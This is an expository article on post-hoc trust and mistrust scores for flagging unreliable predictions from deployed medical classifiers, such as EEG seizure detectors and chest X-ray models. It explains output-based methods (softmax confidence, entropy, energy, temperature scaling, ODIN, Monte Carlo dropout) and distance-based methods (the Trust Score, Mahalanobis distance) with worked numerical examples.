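# Post-hoc trust scores for monitoring deployed medical AI: detecting unreliable predictions, unseen classes and distribution shift

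## What a trust score is asked to detect

A trust score is a number that accompanies a single prediction from a machine-learning model and indicates whether a user should rely on that prediction. Some researchers compute a mistrust score instead, where a high value is a warning. Either kind is post-hoc if engineers can compute it from a finished model without retraining the model. These scores are appealing in medicine because they are available at once, while the staff who use a model seldom learn promptly whether its answers were right.

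Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a specialist may have to look through days of traces to find an epileptic seizure. *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes neural networks trained at Stanford to do that search. Their performance was measured by AUROC, which here is the chance that a clip with a seizure gets a higher seizure probability than a clip without one (100 is perfect, 50 is guessing). The network for adults scored 94 on 60-second clips from other adults. On children from the nearby children's hospital, the paper reports a drop of 14 points, though only 4 with 12-second clips. At Temple University Hospital, the Stanford network scored 4 points below a network trained on Temple's own recordings, which in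 turn scored 16 points lower at Temple than the Stanford network did at Stanford. The Stanford network therefore did about 20 points worse at Temple than at Stanford, but the figures do not show how much of that gap came from the move and how much from Temple's clips possibly being harder.

Two of those researchers later used the same hospitals to test a trust score. Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022) present the method, TRUST-LAPSE, in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*. They trained a seizure detector on Stanford patients aged 20 to 60, then ran it on patients under 20 at the children's hospital, which has similar recording hardware, and on recordings from Temple, where both hardware and patients differ. The detector outputs a seizure probability whether the clip comes from a forty-year-old or a six-year-old, so someone has to decide which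 outputs to believe.

### Why accuracy is hard to track after deployment

The obvious remedy is to keep checking the model against the correct answers, called labels. Saab and colleagues estimated that expert labels for their 136,014 EEG recordings would take more than 25,000 person-hours and cost $3 million. Hospital staff mark suspected seizures during routine work at no extra cost, but when a board-certified reader checked a sample of these marks, only 37% were real seizures, and they covered 45% of the seizures present.

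Even experts often disagree on the correct label. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), five to seven experts read each of 604 EEGs and agreed on the overall reading about 70% of the time. The number of patients in status epilepticus, a state of prolonged or near-continuous seizure that needs urgent treatment, ranged from 4 to 18 depending on which three experts formed the majority. Several authors work for Ceribell, which makes the device and the algorithm under test, and doubt about the reference standard makes the algorithm's errors look less serious. But the range is a simple count and doesn't rest on the authors' interpretation. The experts largely agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but only two of those were cases of status epilepticus, so they disagreed mostly on the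 recordings where the answer mattered.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that the diagnosis needed to check a prediction may arrive days, weeks or months later, and that software which extracts labels automatically can fail when the patient population changes. Sometimes a prediction can never be checked. A systematic review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), notes that a clinical model's recommendation may alter the outcome. If an alarm leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false. Withholding the model's advice from a comparison group would help, where ethics and regulators allow it.

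Five radiology societies say in their 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that it is "not possible" to determine sensitivity and specificity in real time, and suggest using the radiologist's final report as a surrogate for the truth. This is only a partial solution, because the report is not an independent check if the radiologist saw the algorithm's answer while writing it. Many makers plan no checks at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

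### The vocabulary

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, which for the seizure detector are "seizure" and "no seizure". It outputs a class probability for each, such as 0.85 for seizure and 0.15 for no seizure. An embedding is the list of numbers by which an inner layer of the model represents the input. A 60-second clip from 19 electrodes, at 200 readings a second, contains 228,000 numbers, and its embedding is far shorter. The chest X-ray networks examined in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) have embeddings of 1,024 numbers per image. Bhaskhar and colleagues split a classifier into an encoder, which turns the input into an embedding, and a projection head, which turns the embedding into a class. A hospital that has bought a finished X-ray classifier could compute a post-hoc score from its class probabilities,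 or from the embedding if the vendor gives access to it.

The remaining terms describe where an input comes from. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, illustrates them with a classifier of brain MRI scans that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. A new scan of someone from either group, taken on a scanner model used in training, is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data. If the scanner model was absent from training, the scan is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. A scan of a brain with a stroke lesion belongs to an unseen class, because neither label describes it.

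An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the training distribution, such as that stroke patient's scan. Researchers grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. A brain MRI with a large tumour is near-OOD because most of the image still looks like that data, while an MRI of the heart is far-OOD.

The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convention. Gutbrod and colleagues class CT scans of the same Alzheimer's patients as near-OOD, although the labels have not changed, because CT differs so much from MRI that they expect the classifier to fail. Papers also classify age differences inconsistently. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones as a typical example of covariate shift, whereas Bhaskhar and colleagues label the children's EEGs OOD.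 Guan and colleagues also describe concept shift, where the right answer for the same input changes, for instance after a revision of clinical guidelines. A score computed only from the input and the model cannot detect this, because neither has changed.

### The accept-or-flag rule

A score becomes useful once someone ties it to an action. Bhaskhar and colleagues write the rule as follows, for an input $x$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$, mistrust score $s(x)$ and threshold $\tau$:

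$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\hat{y} & \text{if } s(x)\le \tau\\ \text{abstain or flag} & \text{if } s(x)>\tau\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the system accepts a seizure prediction with a mistrust score of 0.3 and sends one with a score of 0.8 to a human reader. If the system uses a trust score instead, it sends the predictions that score below the threshold to the reader.

They set three requirements for a score that drives this rule in daily use. It must be post-hoc, which they say excludes many uncertainty methods because those change how the model is trained. It must be explainable, so that a person can find out why a prediction does or doesn't deserve trust. It must also be actionable, meaning that every prediction leads to a concrete automatic step, such as accepting it, alerting someone or sending the case for relabelling. They say heatmap-style explanations fail this last requirement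 because a person has to inspect each one. Above all, they want the score to perform well, since people abandon a system that keeps rejecting good predictions. By performing well they mean high mistrust for inputs far from the training data, including new classes, and low mistrust for new inputs of the kind the model has learnt. This definition doesn't cover ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs.

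### Three jobs under the word "trust"

That gap matters because "do not trust this prediction" can express three different findings.

A trust score may be asked to detect in-domain errors, where the model gets a familiar kind of input wrong. Saab and colleagues show an example in which their network for children gave seizure probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 on a child's EEG. The trace was highly rhythmic, as seizures often are, but the clinician judged that it was not a seizure. Both the patient and the equipment were of kinds familiar to the network. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, argue that detecting in-domain errors deserves more attention, since most inputs in most deployments are in-domain and no model is free of error.

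A trust score may also need to detect an unseen class. Kore and colleagues describe a chest X-ray classifier that labels an image normal when it shows a disease missing from the classifier's list of classes. The classifier cannot be right about such an image because none of its classes is the correct answer.

The last is distribution shift, where the inputs change, for example because of a different scanner, different electrodes or younger patients. This may or may not make predictions worse. A classifier may work well on a low-contrast X-ray but fail on a CT scan of the same chest.

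A score can therefore do one of these jobs and fail at another. When COVID-19 reached the hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied, their detector picked up a change in the incoming X-rays, while the classifier's AUROC stayed about the same. Badea and colleagues produced the same mismatch deliberately by shifting the embeddings of chest X-rays along directions that have no effect on the output of the network's final layer. The outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, but an alarm on the embeddings went off in all six trials. This artificial shift shows that such false alarms can happen, but not how often real scanners cause them. There is more direct evidence for ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), seven detection methods often ranked altered photographs that the classifier had identified correctly as more suspicious than photographs of new classes, so a threshold strict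 enough to reject the new classes also rejected many correct predictions.

A detector of unusual inputs is unlikely to flag an image that closely resembles the training data, even if the classifier gets it wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues found that methods that detected out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs well were not reliably better at finding in-domain mistakes.

Researchers disagree about what trust scores should be tested on. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish a "failure label", which records whether the classifier was wrong, from an "outlier label", which records whether the input was unusual. In their example, a classifier that tells apes from bears may still correctly classify an ape of a breed missing from its training data, which is an outlier, and may fail by mistaking a familiar ape for a bear. Where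 a classifier exists, they want scores graded on its actual failures. Gutbrod and colleagues defend grading on changed inputs as well, arguing that medical training sets are often too small for a model to cope with new equipment. The first approach suits a clinician, who needs to know whether the answer for one patient is wrong. The second suits an engineer maintaining the model, who wants to hear about a new scanner even if accuracy has held so far. A result for one purpose can mislead when it is used as evidence for the other. In the EEG test of TRUST-LAPSE, for example, the score is meant to flag recordings from other hospitals, whether or not the detector read them correctly.

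### How researchers grade a score

Any such test needs two groups, the inputs that a score should flag and the inputs that it should let through. AUROC is the chance that a random input from the first group has a higher mistrust score than a random input from the second. Suppose two inputs that should be flagged have mistrust scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three that should be let through have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, all except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 83%. Saab and colleagues used the same calculation for seizures, but that is a different question, and a detector can have a high AUROC for seizures and a poor one for its own mistakes.

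FPR80 and FPR95 measure performance at a single threshold, which a working system needs but AUROC does not. The tester adjusts the threshold until the true positive rate, the share of "positive" inputs identified as positive, reaches 80% or 95%, and then reports the false positive rate, the share of "negative" inputs wrongly identified as positive. A lower false positive rate is better. Papers differ on which group they call positive.

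| Study | Positive group | What the false positive rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bhaskhar and colleagues, FPR80 | Inputs to be flagged | Good predictions flagged, when 80% of the bad ones are flagged |
| Bernhardt and colleagues, FPR80 | Correct predictions | Errors let through, when 80% of correct predictions are accepted |
| Liang and colleagues, FPR95 | In-distribution inputs | OOD inputs let through, when 95% of familiar inputs are accepted |

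The last row follows the convention of Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), for example, still uses it.

The five scores above show how much FPR80 depends on which inputs count as positive. If the inputs to be flagged are positive, reaching 80% means catching both of them, which takes a threshold of 0.3. The good input at 0.5 is then flagged needlessly, so FPR80 is one in three, or 33%. If the good inputs are positive, reaching 80% means accepting all three, which takes a threshold of 0.5. The bad input at 0.4 is then accepted too, so FPR80 is one in two, or 50%. AUROC is 83% under either convention, provided the direction of the score is also reversed. In a clinic, a needless flag takes up a reader's time, while accepting a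 bad input leaves a wrong answer unflagged.

Some papers mix the conventions. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, but describe FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified. Taken literally, this definition would fix the rate at 5% for every method, so readers have to check the published code to learn which error FPR95 measures.

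## Computing a score from the model's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into class probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 4, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Because it exponentiates the logits, a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. Most of the scores below reduce the probabilities or the logits to a single number. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs the network several times and compares the outputs.

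### Softmax confidence, entropy and divergence

Softmax confidence is the largest class probability, $\max_k p_k$, which is 0.936 in the example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it for finding both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. It works if the top probability tends to be lower in those cases, even if it is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received 91% on average, but the noise still had lower confidence than the real digit in 90% of noise-digit pairs.

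Bernhardt and colleagues define the score as the probability of the predicted class, which is not always the most probable class. For example, if a cough detector reports a cough only when the probability of a cough is above 0.7, it labels a clip with a probability of 0.6 "no cough", and the score is 0.4.

Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

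Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. In the example, it is 0.27 out of a possible 1.10. High entropy is a reason to distrust a prediction, assuming that the model spreads probability over several classes when the input is doubtful.

A third score measures how far the probabilities are from an even split. Bhaskhar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, with the uniform distribution $U$ in first place:

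$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}$$

A low divergence is the warning sign. Every class has equal weight in the sum, so a class that the model has almost ruled out can dominate the result. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a divergence of 0.93, while 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 give 2.77, although the softmax confidence is 0.9 in both cases. Swapping the two distributions gives a divergence of $\log K-H(p)$, which carries the same information as entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the results of this version closely followed those of softmax confidence.

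In a two-class model, the larger probability determines the smaller one. Softmax confidence, entropy and both divergences therefore rank inputs in the same order, and a hospital with a two-class seizure detector gains nothing by computing more than one of them.

### Why a model can be confident about an unfamiliar input

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so the probabilities only compare those classes with each other. If a classifier of normal and pneumonia chest X-rays is given an X-ray of a broken wrist, it still splits 100% between "normal" and "pneumonia", because it has no "neither" class.

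This alone would not produce high confidence, since the split could be 50:50. High confidence also requires a gap between the logits. Training fits the logits to separate the known classes where there is data, and nothing in ordinary training brings them closer together elsewhere. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling up almost any input pushes the confidence of a ReLU network, a very common type built from piecewise linear functions, towards 100%. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx+a$. When an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits are $\alpha Vx+a$. The gap between the top logit and the others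 then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. In a two-class model, a gap of 3 means a confidence of 95% and a gap of 9 means 99.99%. The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect practically every trained network to meet.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images, though the noise experiment shows that images can cause the same problem. Some networks avoid this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also analysed networks whose logits depend on closeness to the training examples. Far from all of those examples, the logits approach zero and the classes get nearly equal probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes another remedy, an extra class whose probability dominates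 far from the data. Both remedies require building a different model, so neither helps someone who needs a post-hoc score.

### The energy score

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 have the same gaps as 4, 1 and 0, so they also give a confidence of 0.936, even though every logit is 3 lower. The energy score keeps this difference. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

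$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. The first set of logits has an energy of −4.07 and the second −1.07. Higher energy means more mistrust, so the second prediction is the more suspicious.

With $T=1$, the two scores are linked by a simple identity:

$$\log\max_k p_k=E(x)+\max_k z_k$$

In the example, adding the energy and the top logit gives −0.07 for both inputs (−4.07 + 4 and −1.07 + 1), which is the logarithm of their softmax confidence, 0.936. Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. They show that a classifier of animals and vehicles gave a familiar photograph a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

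The energy score relies on familiar inputs having larger logits overall. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar data because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so logits of 4, 1, 0 and 1, −2, −3 give exactly the same loss, and the loss itself does not favour the lower energy. Whether familiar inputs have lower energy in a particular network therefore has to be tested. The problem that Hein and colleagues found also affects energy. If the top logit keeps rising as an input moves away from the training data, the energy keeps falling and the input looks increasingly familiar.

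In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) conclude from EEG tests that output-based scores, including energy, are better at indicating how uncertain a classifier is about its answer than whether the recording is unfamiliar.

### Temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks are often overconfident even on familiar data. One reason they give is that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the training loss further by raising its confidence. Their remedy divides every logit by the same temperature before the softmax:

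$$p_k(T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits 4, 1 and 0 by a temperature $T$ of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the predicted class. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the correct labels of a held-out set most probable. For one image classifier with 100 classes, choosing $T$ this way cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

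Temperature scaling assumes that future cases resemble the held-out set. It can also go wrong if that set is small. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that if the model happens to classify every held-out case correctly, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which gives every prediction 100% confidence. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence.

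Better calibration does not mean better detection of errors. With two classes, confidence depends only on the size of the gap $d$ between the logits:

$$\max_k p_k(T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|d|/T}}$$

A case with a gap of 4 has a confidence of 0.98, and a case with a gap of 2 has 0.88. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.88 and 0.73. The larger gap has the higher confidence at any temperature, so the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same. Bernhardt and colleagues show this with 10,000 simulated predictions from two models that give identical answers. One model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, and the other's is that number compressed into the range 0.9 to 1. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both detect mistakes with an AUROC of 82%.

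Temperature scaling can still change a system's decisions if its threshold stays fixed. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, fitted a temperature of 8.57 to a two-class cough detector that reported a cough above a probability of 0.7. The softened probabilities of many real coughs fell below 0.7, so the team lowered the threshold to 0.54. That corresponds to about 0.80 on the original scale, which made the detector stricter than before. The share of reported coughs that were real rose from 51% to 60%, and the share of real coughs it reported fell from 83% to 70%. Temperature scaling did not change the order of the clips by cough probability, although Solkhan and colleagues write that calibration is needed to make confidence "rankable".

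### ODIN

With three or more classes, temperature can change how cases rank by confidence, and Liang and colleagues use this in ODIN to detect unfamiliar images. For example, a familiar image of a dog might have logits of 2 for "dog", 0 for "cat" and −8 for "truck", while an unfamiliar image has logits of 3, 0 and 0. The ordinary softmax confidence is 0.88 for the dog and 0.91 for the unfamiliar image, because it depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits. At a temperature of 1,000, the values are 0.3347 and 0.3340, which reverses the order. The score then depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in real networks, where familiar images often had one logit close to the top one and several far below it.

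ODIN's other step nudges every input value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence, and then computes the confidence of the altered input $\tilde{x}$:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how much the logarithm of the confidence changes with each input value. The method assumes that this gradient is larger for familiar inputs, so the nudge raises their confidence more and widens the gap between them and unfamiliar inputs.

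*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to its high temperature, on the grounds that this brings the score back towards the raw logits. This is true only of the gaps between the logits. Logits of 4, 1, 0 and 1, −2, −3 give the same softmax at every temperature, so ODIN's temperature step doesn't recover the logits' overall level, which the energy score preserves. In a two-class model, the temperature has no effect on ODIN's ranking, so any improvement over softmax confidence has to come from the nudge to the input.

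### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network $M$ times. If $p_t$ is the probability of a seizure on pass $t$, the mean and variance are

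$$\bar{p}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}p_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}(p_t-\bar{p})^2$$

The variance serves as the mistrust score. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the passes approximate a sample of the networks that are plausible given the training data. Ideally, these networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on others. Three passes that output 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.027. Three passes that all output 0.5 have a variance of zero, although each is as undecided as possible. Some researchers therefore use the entropy of the mean output $\bar{p}$, which reflects both disagreement between passes and indecision within each pass.

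Neither version helps when every pass makes the same mistake. If all the passes give a harmless rhythmic EEG a seizure probability of 0.98, the variance is zero and the entropy is low, as they would be for an obvious seizure. This can easily happen because the passes share one set of trained weights. Solkhan and colleagues saw this in their cough detector, which classified the sound of people counting or reciting letters as coughs. The passes hardly disagreed, and the average entropy was lower for wrong predictions (0.45) than for correct ones (0.57).

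*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports a related weakness. Dropout's uncertainty stayed more even across the input space, while the benchmark methods became less certain away from the training data. However, *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) cites two studies in which dropout was useful. In one, it identified multiple sclerosis lesions that a model had outlined badly. In the other, it located individual errors poorly but predicted which patients' brain tumour outlines had failed overall.

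### Access and cost

The scores differ in what they need from the model and in how much computation they add.

| Score | What it needs | Extra computation per case |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Probability of the predicted class | Almost none |
| Entropy, divergence | All class probabilities | Almost none |
| Energy | Raw logits | Almost none |
| Temperature scaling | All class probabilities, and labelled cases to fit $T$ | Almost none |
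| ODIN | Gradients with respect to the input, and values for $T$ and $\varepsilon$ | One backward pass and a second forward pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout, and a way to leave it on | Usually 10 or more forward passes |

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling gives the same result from the probabilities as from the logits. Energy must be computed from the logits, because the probabilities add up to one and using their logarithms instead gives an energy of zero for every input. Some two-class models have only a single logit, with the other fixed at zero, so their energy depends only on the probability of the positive class and adds no information to it.

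The settings for ODIN are harder to obtain. Liang and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, but a hospital rarely has examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will face. Bhaskhar and colleagues, like Bomatter and Gouk, instead took a temperature of 1,000 and an input nudge of 0.0014 from the earlier image experiments. The effect of a nudge this size depends on the scale of the input, so a value that suits photographs may not suit EEG voltages.

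The main choice with dropout is the number of passes. Bhaskhar and colleagues used 10, which multiplied the running time by 10, and Solkhan and colleagues used 20, or 5 to 10 on a wearable device. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

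## Computing a score from distances to known data

Output-based scores such as softmax confidence fail when an unfamiliar input produces a confident output. Distance scores instead measure how far the input's embedding lies from a reference set of known-good samples, usually taken from the training data. If a stroke patient's brain scan lies far from every scan in the reference set, its mistrust score is high even when the classifier gives "Alzheimer's" a probability of 99%.

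### The Trust Score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. If a model predicts "seizure" for a clip that lies much closer to the normal clips than to the seizure clips, the prediction is suspicious.

The method first removes outliers from each class. Around each sample, it draws the smallest ball that contains $k$ samples of that class, with $k=10$ in the experiments. A large ball means the sample lies in a sparse region, so the method drops the fraction $\alpha$ of samples with the largest balls. With 160 seizure clips and $\alpha=1/16$, it would drop 10.

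This filtering step protects the score from labelling mistakes. Suppose someone has labelled one seizure clip as normal. A new seizure clip beside it would then seem very close to the normal class, and a correct prediction of seizure would get a low score. The mislabelled clip has few normal clips around it, so the filter is likely to remove it. But the filter may also remove examples of a rare but genuine form of seizure, because these may lie in a sparse region too.

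For an input $x$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$, the Trust Score is

$$\xi(x)=\frac{\min_{c\neq\hat{y}} d(x,H_c)}{d(x,H_{\hat{y}})}$$

where $H_c$ contains the remaining samples of class $c$ and $d$ is the distance to the nearest of them. A clip that lies 2 units from the seizure class and 6 from the normal class has a score of 3 if the model predicts "seizure", and 0.33 if it predicts "normal". A score of 1 means that both classes are equally close. Software from the company Seldon builds a search tree for each class, which avoids comparing the input with every sample.

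### What the theorem promises

Jiang and colleagues prove that a model with a high enough Trust Score probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for a given input, and that a model with a low enough score probably disagrees with it. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate one possible from the same inputs, but it still makes mistakes where classes overlap. If 60 of every 100 clips with a certain rhythmic pattern are seizures, it labels all 100 as seizures and gets 40 wrong. A model that always agrees with it makes the same 40 mistakes. Jiang and colleagues therefore say their theorem guarantees only that the score can predict when a classifier is making an "unreasonable decision", not that it can predict misclassification.

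The proof assumes that closeness goes with probability. There must be a margin $\gamma$ such that class $i$ is more probable than class $j$ whenever the distance to $i$, divided by the distance to $j$, is below $1-\gamma$. As the amount of reference data grows, the result approaches

$$\xi(x)>\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Rightarrow\text{agreement},\qquad \xi(x)<1-\gamma\Rightarrow\text{disagreement}$$

With $\gamma=0.2$, the model agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier when the score is above 1.25 and disagrees when it is below 0.8. The theorem does not cover scores between these values, and this range widens with less data. Much of the conclusion is already in the assumption that a point closer to a class is more likely to belong to it. The proof also shows that a finite, noisy sample can locate the classes well enough for the result to hold. The assumption has to be tested for each EEG embedding.

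In the original experiments, the Trust Score detected mistakes better than the model's confidence did on datasets with few input variables. On images it gave little or no improvement, even with embeddings reduced to 20 numbers. It has also done poorly on some medical datasets.

### Why the ratio can miss an unseen class

The Trust Score is a ratio of distances, so it does not show how far an input is from the reference data. An input 30 units from the predicted class and 90 from the nearest other class scores 90/30 = 3, the same as the clip with distances of 2 and 6. If neighbouring samples in the reference set are usually 1 or 2 units apart, the clip is close to the reference data, but the input at distance 30 resembles nothing in the set. That input could belong to a class the model never learned, and its score would still support the prediction.

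Geometry limits this problem. An input 30 units from the predicted class can score 3 only if the nearest sample of that class is at least 60 units from the other class. If that gap is 60, an input 600 units from the predicted class cannot score above 1.1. Inputs moderately far outside one class, on the side facing away from the others, are therefore the most likely to get undeserved trust. A very distant input scores close to 1, just like an ordinary borderline case. Jiang and colleagues suggest also using Trust Scores to detect distribution shift, but engineers would then need to record the distance to the predicted class alongside the ratio.

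Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, object instead that the Trust Score's formula is fixed by hand. Their method, NeighborAgg, finds an input's nearest neighbours in every class and turns each distance $d$ into a similarity $e^{-d}$. A small network, trained on labelled validation data, then combines these similarities with the classifier's own probabilities. A distance of 2 gives a similarity of 0.14 and a distance of 30 gives practically zero, so this method does retain absolute distance. But when an input is far from all the known data, every similarity is practically zero and the result depends only on the classifier's probabilities, which may be overconfident there. Xiong and colleagues designed the method to find mistakes on familiar data, and it improved the AUROC for that task by about 2% on average across tabular datasets.

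### Mahalanobis distance

A shift of 4 units in an embedding may be routine in one direction and extraordinary in another. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by scaling each direction by how much the data vary along it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) use it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They average the training embeddings of each class $c$ to get its mean, $\mu_c$. They also compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. If $h(x)$ is the embedding of a new input, its mistrust score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

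$$s(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

For example, suppose a class's embeddings contain two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 1. One input's embedding is offset from the class mean by (4, 0) and another's by (0, 4). Both are 4 units from the mean in Euclidean distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/4 = 4 and 4²/1 = 16, because the first offset is two standard deviations and the second is four.

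The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, the multi-dimensional version of a bell curve. Lee and colleagues justify this with the known result that if all classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax. They infer that a network with a softmax output may have Gaussian embeddings. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) that this does not follow. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its outputs formed two clouds of clearly different shapes. However, Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax, which gives their assumption some experimental support.

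Their detection results depended heavily on additions to the basic formula. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The basic score had an AUROC of 93.9%, better than softmax confidence at 89.9% but worse than ODIN at 96.7%. Either shifting the input slightly towards the nearest class or combining distances from several layers raised the AUROC above ODIN's, and doing both raised it to 99.1%. They set each layer's weight by fitting a small model to validation samples. When Gutbrod and colleagues later tested the multi-layer version, they included OOD examples in these samples, which gave it the same advantage that Liang and colleagues gave ODIN.

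### One covariance matrix or one per class

Lee and colleagues use a single covariance matrix for all classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, and not the covariance of the whole dataset. The covariance of the whole dataset also includes the gap between the class means, so using it would make an input halfway between "seizure" and "normal" look less unusual than it is.

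Sharing a matrix assumes that every class has the same shape and spread. Giving each class its own matrix removes that assumption but makes a very spread-out class seem close to everything. For example, if class A has variances of 4 and 1, and class B has variances of 100 and 100, an input offset by (4, 0) from A and by (15, 0) from B has squared distances of 4 and 2.25, so B appears nearer. Ahuja and colleagues say that with separate matrices, the score must also include the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which measures the overall spread of the class. This adds 1.4 to A and 9.2 to B, giving 5.4 and 11.5, so A becomes the better match.

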